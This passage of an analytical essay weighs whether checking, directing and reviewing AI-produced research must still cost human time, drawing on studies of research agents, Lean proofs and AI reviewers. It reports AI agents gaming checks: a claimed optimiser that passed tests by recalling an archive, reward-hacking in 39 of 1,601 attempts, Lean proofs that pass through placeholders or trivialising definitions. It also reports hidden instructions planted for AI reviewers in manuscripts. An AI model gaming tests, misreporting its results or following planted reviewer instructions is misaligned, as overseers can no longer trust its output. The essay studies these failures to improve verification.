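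People have a financial reason to use such work unchecked. Suppose a draft is worth $1,000 to a company if it is right, and four in five drafts are right. An unchecked draft then earns $800 on average and costs $280. A three-day check at $500 a day costs $1,500, more than the draft could earn, so the company uses it unchecked. If the wrong drafts mostly hurt the company's customers, the company has little reason to reconsider. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost to others a Trojan horse externality.

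Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, partly because junior staff get less practice and partly because senior staff write down what they know, which turns their judgement into training data for their replacements. They call this second effect the codifier's curse.

### Does checking have to cost human time?

The model's pessimistic conclusion assumes that the cost to verify stays tied to people. Mathematics challenges that assumption most. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and 17 to produce and check the Lean version. The Yang–Mills committee declared itself satisfied with a 1,147-page proof 15 days after the announcement, though its members do not fully understand it. People only had to compare a formal statement and its definitions with the intended problem. That work grows with the length of the statement, which can be short even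 when the proof is long. In a field that can write its claims as code, the cost to verify correctness has started to behave like a cost to automate.

The part of checking that people still do can go wrong, and at present it is slow. Hansen's team took four weeks to publish its finding that the Navier–Stokes code and paper do not match, even though this was the best-known new proof in the world. Few of the 722 manuscripts will get as much attention.

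Research on chip-design software shows how far this could spread outside mathematics. Zhu and colleagues used AI to classify 2,380 papers from their field by title and abstract, and judged that 97.7% described research that can run from start to finish on a computer. In such a field, agents can test their own ideas almost without limit. In one of the trials, an agent claimed to have built a general optimiser for a type of programmable chip. The program passed hundreds of checks, but it was looking up good solutions in a stored archive. The checks correctly confirmed that each circuit worked, but didn't test whether the program could handle a circuit it had not seen. Testing it on inputs missing from the archive revealed this immediately.

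A computer could run the test that caught the program as easily as the ones it had passed, but people had to think of the right question. They have to do this only once for each kind of claim, rather than for each result, so one good test can cover thousands of later results until agents find a way around it. This is much better for reviewers than reading every draft. In the model, human time would then limit how many new kinds of claim a field can check, while the number of results could grow freely.

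Catalini and colleagues think the cost to verify can be lowered, and they recommend investing in tools that record what agents do and in training that makes human checkers more capable. Their forecast of a widening gap therefore depends on automation improving faster than verification. Their codifier's curse, in which experts turn their judgement into data that trains their own replacements, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that checking must remain human, because some of those replacements should be able to review. Catalini and colleagues would answer that machines trained on the same data miss the same errors, which can be measured.

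The assumption holds up best in laboratory science, though human time is only part of the reason. The fibrosis group also has to wait for its cells to grow.

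## Choosing questions and changing course: can agents direct research?

In the swarm runs, the agents picked their own problems, and the two researchers gave them little more than a scope. If agents could always work like that, premise 4 would be false for direction, and it would hardly matter that PIs are few and busy. Whether they can depends on the skills that direction involves, of which there are at least four.

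The fibrosis PI needs all four skills. Choosing the question means picking this disease and deciding which proteins to consider. Designing the decisive test means finding an experiment that would settle whether a protein drives the scarring, such as blocking that protein in tissue from patients of similar ages. Noticing a dead end means dropping the favourite candidate in the fourth month instead of the tenth. Judging when the work is good enough means deciding whether the evidence would convince a sceptical drug company. An agent could easily be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

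### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues took one research question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the findings or remember them from training. One question was whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that can be adjusted by editing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data will do badly on new data. The researchers who had submitted the papers wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Since people chose the questions, it tests the other skills of directing research and provides little evidence about whether agents can choose good questions.

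Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for renting GPUs. It could browse the web, start subagents, and have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a subagent using the NeurIPS review form. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. They gave no advice about the research itself.

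The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, and typeset complete papers. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers. The one on personality traits scored 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm scored 1.

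Much of the trouble began when the agents abandoned reasonable hypotheses after testing them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the test detects a real effect only 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls only to 42%, which is no reason to drop it. If the test detected real effects 90% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to about 10%. The agents treated results from weak tests as if they came from strong ones. The agent working on the alarm discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

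The agents gave up on ideas too early but never abandoned a project. The personality agent had planned to compare three methods over roughly 42 hours, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach afterwards. Although they routinely used subagents for other work, they rarely used one to start again without knowledge of the failed attempts.

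The agents also had warning that their work was not good enough. Their own review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and usually ended in "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected firmly. A doctoral student with the same reviews and several days left would probably have started over. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

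Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds: poor judgement of the standard for publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. The drift included exceeding the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected the papers unread. They do not list dishonesty as a failure; the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data did not support them, and reported the negative results.

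A repeat of the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, went much the same way. This agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on going through hypotheses, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

### What two rejections can support

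Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right for each paper and the outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row about one time in 16. So the grades alone are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

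The logs are better evidence. The same habits appeared in all five runs (two pilots, two main runs and one with the second model), so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But every run used the same two questions, and both came from machine-learning papers that report experiments.

The graders were co-authors of the study, had their own way of answering each question, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. The rules may have caused one of the failures. Each agent had to submit a paper and could not answer that it had found nothing worth reporting, so an agent that wrote up a weak negative result was partly following instructions.

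The study therefore supports only the claim that strong models of mid-2026, working unsupervised for six days on an open question with plenty of money, did the labour of research but failed at directing it. It gives no failure rate, and no evidence about how an agent would do with ten minutes of advice from a good supervisor on the second day. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its use in frontier AI research. They plan further runs with newer models, and a result from August 2026 could be out of date within months.

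### Agents that pick their own problems

Gusev and Bernal Neira report nearly the opposite experience. They write that their simple procedure succeeded where their earlier tools had not, and describe the change as taking themselves out of the loop. The earlier tools presumably ran on older models, so better models may explain as much of the improvement as removing human supervision does.

The choice of model does not explain why the two studies came out differently, because some of the swarm results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed the repeat of the alarm question.

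The kind of work explains more, because the swarms mostly did theory, where a finished proof settles the question and a computer can sometimes confirm it. An agent working on a proof does not have to decide how many patients or datasets would be enough. The only experimental work in the swarm collection is a set of proposals that nobody has carried out.

Freedom to choose the question also makes the other parts of directing research easier. An agent told to find any new result in a broad field can drop a hard problem for an easier one, and its results will cover only the problems that worked out. The agents in the shadow evaluation, by contrast, had one question each. A student told to discover something publishable about lungs is much more likely to succeed than one told to find out whether a particular protein causes fibrosis, but the result may not be one that anyone needed.

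The graders differed as well. Experts who had spent months on the same questions judged the two NeurIPS attempts against the standard of a leading conference. Gusev and Bernal Neira checked part of their own collection, looking mainly for errors. A correct but minor theorem would pass that check, but a reviewer for a top conference might reject it as minor. The swarms therefore show that agents can find questions they can answer, but not yet that they can find questions worth a specialist's time.

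Some of the best results from agents avoid this problem because other people chose the question long ago. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model didn't prove it. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents, and proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. The model chose the partial result and every step towards it. The employee needed no expertise to pick the topic, because mathematicians already agreed that it mattered.

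When agents work on a famous open problem, somebody has already chosen the question for them. Fields have many such problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Until these problems run out, agents can contribute a great deal without choosing any questions. But the problems vary in quality, and somebody still has to decide which ones deserve the computing power and, in a laboratory, the cell cultures.

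### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, did far better on a problem where it could measure its own progress. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy, and giving in to tricks that get round safety rules. Five agents at a time worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, and tried again.

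The score combined three to five public tests of the behaviour, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. They threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one more test hidden to see whether the gains carried over, and found that they did for all ten behaviours.

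For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours, and could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues give rates of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

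The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by chance. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Yet according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

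Chen and colleagues also tested human direction more directly by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting another 30 choose their own starting point. Agents in the first group were told to try the idea faithfully, improve on it, and abandon it if something else clearly won. The two groups reached similar scores, and giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either. An expert's opening suggestion adds little when an agent can quickly try 150 things and see which works. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all of the agents began by reading a survey of earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed followed the same published technique.

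People did the most important part of the directing when they built the score. When Chen and colleagues let the agents improve their results on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Success depended on people deciding that several different tests had to improve together, and that a method which made the model less capable should not count. This took skill in designing a decisive test, but people did it once and reused the score for 1,601 methods. They could also use the score to identify dead ends and decide when to stop, because a method that doesn't work gets a low score and a run can end when the scores level off.

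Giving agents a score to improve can lead them to cheat. An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but an agent that pursued the score harder and hid its reasoning might be harder to catch.

They limit their claim to problems with usable tests, and warn that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. The main question for premise 4 is therefore how much research has such a test, or could have one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that a great deal of AI research does, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it.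 Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

AI companies have used agents for research longer and more heavily than anyone else, and they publish figures about it. They choose what to measure and do the measuring themselves, sometimes with their own models as judges. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders' evidence on how far AI research is automated comes almost entirely from such patchy, voluntary releases.

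The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours, or on average roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The figure doesn't measure how much agents accomplish, since an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend the hour waiting for a program to finish.

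OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that its staff still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and that people still decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

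It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This is limited evidence that agents do little directing, because a decision takes few words. "Drop this protein and try the other one" is eight words, and the code that follows may run to thousands of lines, so planning would take up a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it. A more informative finding is that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, but it does not say how long the interventions took or whether the tasks would have failed without them. It also relied on an AI classifier to identify the successful tasks.

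Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models steer research. It searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher led the work off course. It then showed several of its models the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

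Anthropic points out that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so this is not a fair comparison between people and models. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, each making a poor choice one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. If someone looks only at the researcher's poor choices, the model will do better in about nine cases out of ten. Real detours probably happen at hard moments when the model would struggle too, so an equally good model would score lower than that. But a model that scores 64% could easily steer worse than the researchers over a whole project, because the sample leaves out the moments when the researcher was right and the model would have gone wrong.

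The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Each case concerns the next step in a session, such as what to check when a training run keeps crashing. Choosing that step is much closer to noticing a dead end than to deciding which model to train, and Anthropic says that large gaps persist in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

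Anthropic's newest measure appeared in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic placed its own work on the scale using internal records such as Slack messages. "Leads" is the second-highest level. It means only that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so the person has still chosen the task. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, so roughly two thirds is at the lower level, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. A system would identify the problem itself only at the highest level, and Anthropic has found no area of its work that reaches it.

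The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, because generous ratings would explain it only if they had become much more generous over that time. Still, readers have reason to be careful with such self-assessments. METR (2026), a review by a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier work had shown that people answer such questions badly. In a separate poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

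Anthropic has so far attributed its staff's shortages of time more to checking work than to choosing what to work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. This is consistent with the other evidence. Engineers with a long list of known problems can assign tasks faster than they can read the results.

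### How many projects can one person lead?

Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for research, about the same as the 1,000 hours a year assumed earlier for a PI. If each project needs two hours of direction a week, the lead can run 10 projects. If agents learn to do most of the steering and each project needs only ten minutes, the same person can run 120. In general the number is

$$N = \frac{T}{d + c + v}$$

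where $T$ is the lead's weekly time and $d$ is the direction that each project needs. The other two terms are easy to forget. Before giving useful advice, the lead has to remember where the project stands and what went wrong last week, which takes $c$ hours. The lead may also have to check the finished results, which takes $v$ hours per project in an average week.

Suppose catching up takes ten minutes, whether the advice is long or short. If each project produces one result every four weeks, and each result takes three working days to check, as Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their drafts, checking takes six hours a week per project.

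| What takes the lead's time | Projects at two hours of direction | Projects at ten minutes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 10 | 120 |
| Direction and catching up | 9 | 60 |
| Direction, catching up and checking | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The time a lead spends catching up on a project hardly matters when directing it takes two hours, but it halves the number of projects the lead can direct when each takes ten minutes to direct. A good summary would help if the agent knows what the lead needs to hear. In the shadow evaluation, the fatal problems appeared in the AI reviews among dozens of minor ones, and a lead with ten minutes could miss them, as the agents did.

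When a lead has ten minutes a week for each project, it also matters how those minutes are spread. The agents in the shadow evaluation committed to weak approaches within ten hours, so a supervisor who checked only on Mondays would have found a finished bad paper. If the lead instead spends two minutes on each project every working day, and needs another ten minutes to catch up each time, a project takes an hour a week and the lead can run 20. Students make mistakes more slowly, which is one reason a weekly meeting works for them.

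In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the heavy users direct more projects, run more attempts at each one, or waste more. If their projects have automatic tests, like those in the alignment study, they may need to review only the most successful attempts.

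The lead whose projects have no such test gains much less. With checking included, cutting direction from two hours to ten minutes raises the number of projects from 2.4 to 3.2, about 30%, because almost all of the remaining time goes on reading results. Keeping direction at two hours and halving checking to three hours would raise it to 3.9.

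## Handing review to AI: accuracy, independence and audits

A lead whose projects have no automatic test would benefit far more from a cheap, reliable reviewer than from agents that steer themselves. Premise 4 is that AI cannot review well enough, or that people will not allow it to. Researchers can measure whether AI reviews well enough, and the answer depends on what it has to check.

Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish mechanical checks, in which a program follows a fixed procedure, from judgement by AI agents and judgement by people.

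| Who or what checks | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Whether a proof is valid; whether the code gives the reported numbers | Whether the claim is the intended one, is new, or matters |
| AI agents | Whether an argument holds and matches the claim, with some error rate | Mistakes that the agents share with the author |
| People | The same questions, with a different error rate | Anything beyond the hours they have |

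None of the three can replicate a laboratory experiment by reading about it, so checking the fibrosis group's main finding requires more cell cultures, whoever reviews the paper.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In Lean, a small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from a shared library of checked mathematics. The core is short enough for people to audit, and once they have done so, they can trust the proofs it accepts without reading them, provided those proofs make no improper assumptions.

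A bad proof can get through Lean if its author writes the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, because Lean then assumes that step. Testers usually run a model's proof through Lean and also search its text for the word. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) showed that these two checks are not enough. Vamshi and Yang tested three small proof-writing models on four sets of problems. In one setting, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced 44 proofs that passed both checks, on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. When they had Lean list every assumption behind each proof, they found that 19 of the 44 depended on the placeholder. A library-search command had left those gaps without writing "sorry" in the text.

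The 44 proofs came from a search that made 128 attempts per problem and used Lean's verdicts to decide where to look next. When the model simply wrote 128 proofs per problem, 8 of the 18 that passed were false. The search therefore multiplied the numbers of real and false proofs by about two and a half. Vamshi and Yang ran this comparison only once, and they do not blame the search for the false proofs. The other two models produced no false proofs, and neither did DeepSeek's model on the other sets of problems. The remedy is one extra command per proof, which a computer can run on any number of proofs once somebody knows to ask for it.

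That command does not expose a shortcut in a definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 case study of a swarm of research agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of such a shortcut, not a real proof. Suppose an agent has to prove the still unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it may write its own definition of "prime". If its definition counts every whole number above 1 as prime, the proof takes one line, because any even number above 2 is 2 plus a whole number above 1. Every step is valid and the list of assumptions is clean, but the theorem is no longer about primes.

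Honest authors make similar mistakes. In a formalisation of a result about gases, a human reader caught a statement that was true only because a class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automatic check for whether the meaning was preserved rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors. A person or an agent still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, as Hansen's team did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

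Few fields can use this kind of check today. Mathematics has a large library of checked results, but most other subjects have almost none, although researchers have begun to formalise parts of high-energy physics and theories of how gases stick to surfaces. Even with a full library, Lean could only show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Experiments would still have to test whether those assumptions describe a real gas or a real lung.

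### Rerunning the calculations

Many more fields publish results that come from code, which a computer can rerun. People rarely rerun it because doing so takes days. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

AI agents have started to review research. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. In another test, automated verifiers caught nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted in replication packages, as long as the verifiers had the logs. They were worse at noticing when a paper's description didn't match its code. These mismatches matter more for trust, because code can run without errors and still not do what the paper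 says.

In a randomised study, 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams of people alone succeeded 94% of the time, teams that used AI as an assistant 91%, and teams that let the AI lead about 37%. The study is often quoted as evidence against handing this work to AI. If the three groups were of similar size, the gap between 94% and 91% amounts to about one team, so the assistant made no visible difference. The AI-led teams did much worse, but they used older tools. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. On its hardest tasks the top score was 21% in 2024, but a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the benchmark's maintainers now regard it as solved. The tasks differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the 37% is not a sound basis for planning unless the study is repeated.

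### What AI reviewers find

An AI's ability to read a paper critically is harder to test than its ability to rerun the paper's code. Many earlier studies measured whether an AI reviewer reached the same verdict as human referees. That is a poor target, because two NeurIPS committees reached opposite verdicts on a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead graded each criticism in the reviews separately.

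The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose referee reports are public. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the manuscripts as they stood before human review. Then 45 scientists, each working on papers from their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether the correct ones were significant, and whether the significant ones came with enough evidence.

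The GPT-5.2 reviewer scored 60.0% on the three criteria combined, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two AI reviewers were about level with the best human, and all three beat the worst-rated human on every criterion. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

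The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, and AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the combined score is roughly the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, an average AI review contains about 2.5 good criticisms and an average human review about 4.2. An editor who wants to know everything wrong with a paper might still prefer the human review. All 82 papers were also eventually published, so the study cannot show whether an AI reviewer would have kept a bad paper from being published.

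A perhaps more useful finding than the ranking is that 26% of the AI reviewers' points had not been raised by any human reviewer. Some of these points came from files that referees often skip, such as the source code that came with about three quarters of the papers. One AI reviewer read a chemistry paper's code and pointed out that a central calculation would crash if two stored molecular shapes were nearly identical. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. The three that caused most of the incorrect criticisms were a poor grasp of a subfield's customary methods, losing track of material spread over many files, and treating minor issues as serious. Kim and colleagues conclude that current AI reviewers can complement human ones but should not replace them.

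Conferences have tried AI reviewers at scale, in more limited roles. AAAI's AI reviews carried no score or recommendation, so the pilot did not test how well an AI would decide which papers to accept. ICLR gave AI an even smaller role in a randomised trial at its 2025 meeting. An AI system read some of the human reviewers' drafts and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague complaint specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. This kind of help may make an hour of human review more productive, but it does not replace any human review time.

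AI reviewers seem weaker at judging whether a result is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 test in which 18 models compared a paper with a possible earlier source. The models often gave the right verdict but justified it soundly far less often. A tool that screens mathematical results for novelty found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched, though a person searching the same collections would also have missed it. The models in the 18-model test were older than the ones behind the swarm corpus, so these results also need repeating with newer models.

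### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

An editor who distrusts one AI reviewer can cheaply add more, but how much they help depends on how often they miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of serious error 30% of the time. If two reviewers miss errors independently, both miss the same one 9% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both miss it 18% of the time, so the second reviewer lowers the miss rate by 12 percentage points instead of 21.

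For a panel that votes, a standard formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into a number of independent reviewers. If $n$ reviewers have an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. However many reviewers join the panel, its worth never exceeds $1/r$.

| Reviewers on the panel | Worth at $r = 0$ | Worth at $r = 0.1$ | Worth at $r = 0.44$ |
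|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers. Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, or a similar question, and used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation on the main set was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. The average was 0.44 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was worth 2.0.

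Combining the panel's votes therefore helped little. On the main set, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Unanimity among AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent.

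Kohli tried several remedies. Weighting the votes by each judge's record closed very little of the gap, and no stable method of combining votes closed more than 11%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges.

That last result complicates the common advice to have a different developer's model check the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents built on one company's models check work from the other's, and they say this reduces the correlation without removing it. In Kohli's data the reduction is small, from about 0.44 between models from the same developer to 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers. In the experiments by Vamshi and Yang, a prover solved 84.2% of a set of problems when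 it scored its own partial plans, 86.1% when another developer's model scored them, and 82.7% when a third developer's model did.

Kohli's numbers may not apply directly to peer review. Kohli counts a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, so nine models that share a sensible minority opinion on an ambiguous item all appear to make the same mistake. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The judges were also mostly older models, and picking a label is very different from reviewing a paper.

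Kim and colleagues provide the closest evidence on actual papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made overlapping criticisms 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of perspectives, but a second AI reviewer still mostly raises different points. Overlap matters less when reviewers list faults than when they vote, because a reviewer adds something whenever one of the listed faults is new. If an editor can get only one more opinion after the first AI review, a human one should still add the most. A formal check or a rerun of the code also fails in different ways from a model reading prose.

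### Authors who write for the reviewer

A reviewer that gives nearly the same answer every time can help both honest and dishonest authors. Wang and colleagues report that people have found instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, hidden from human readers. In controlled studies, changes that add no scientific evidence have shifted an AI reviewer's judgement, and repeated feedback from an AI reviewer has helped to tune a manuscript to get a better assessment. Some of this is legitimate, since authors should benefit from writing more clearly. But a higher score for the same science shows only that the reviewer responds to presentation.

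Models also tend to rate their own output more favourably than output from other sources, which matters when the same few models write and review the papers. Reviewing with a different developer's model may reduce this bias more than it reduces shared errors, though the evidence above does not test this.

Tuning can happen without any intent to deceive. In the swarm runs, five fresh agents reviewed the draft in each round, and the rounds continued until no major issue remained. A journal that then sent the draft to a similar AI reviewer would learn little from a favourable report, because the agents had already revised the paper until a set of AI reviewers was satisfied.

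Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors can query it and adapt. The 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study appeared between January 2020 and October 2025, and most were presumably written for human referees. The 60.0% score may not apply to papers whose authors checked them with GPT-5.2 first.

### Three hundred random checks

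All of these results describe particular models on particular papers. A field that wants to know whether it can rely on AI review of its own results can measure that directly, by having experts check a random sample of what the AI reviewers have accepted. If a share $p$ of the accepted results is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing wrong is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of results are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 4.9%. So if experts check 300 results and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the results are wrong. If they find six errors, the best estimate is 2%, and the true figure probably lies between 0.7% and 4.3%.

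The number of results does not appear in the formula. The table assumes that an expert needs half a day per check.

| Results that AI reviewers accepted | Days to check all of them | Days for 300 random checks | Chance that the sample includes one particular result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 150 | 0.03% |

The third column gives the best argument against the conclusion that human time must set the pace of research. Even if agents multiplied their output a thousandfold while the experts' work stayed the same, researchers would still know how far to trust that output. Premise 4 would then fail for any kind of result whose audits came back clean.

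Auditing a sample saves time only when the collection is large. An audit would be pointless for the 53 items from the swarm runs, because the sample of 300 would be larger than the collection. Half a day per check is also optimistic for some work. At the three days per item that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed, 300 checks would take one person 900 working days, or nearly four years.

Experts would also have to repeat the work, because an error rate applies only to a particular model reviewing a particular kind of result. Gusev and Bernal Neira want a new audit whenever the models change, and would move each kind of result from human to agent judgement, or back, depending on the audit results. A field with ten kinds of result and AI reviewers that change four times a year would need 12,000 checks a year. At half a day each, these would occupy 25 experts full-time. Human hours would no longer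 grow with the number of results, but they would grow with the variety of research and the pace of new models, and agents may well increase both.

Experts can avoid some of this work by stopping before they finish all 300 checks if the reviewer turns out to be bad. When one accepted result in five is wrong, they will find the first error after five checks on average. Sequential designs formalise this with a rule for deciding after each check whether to continue.

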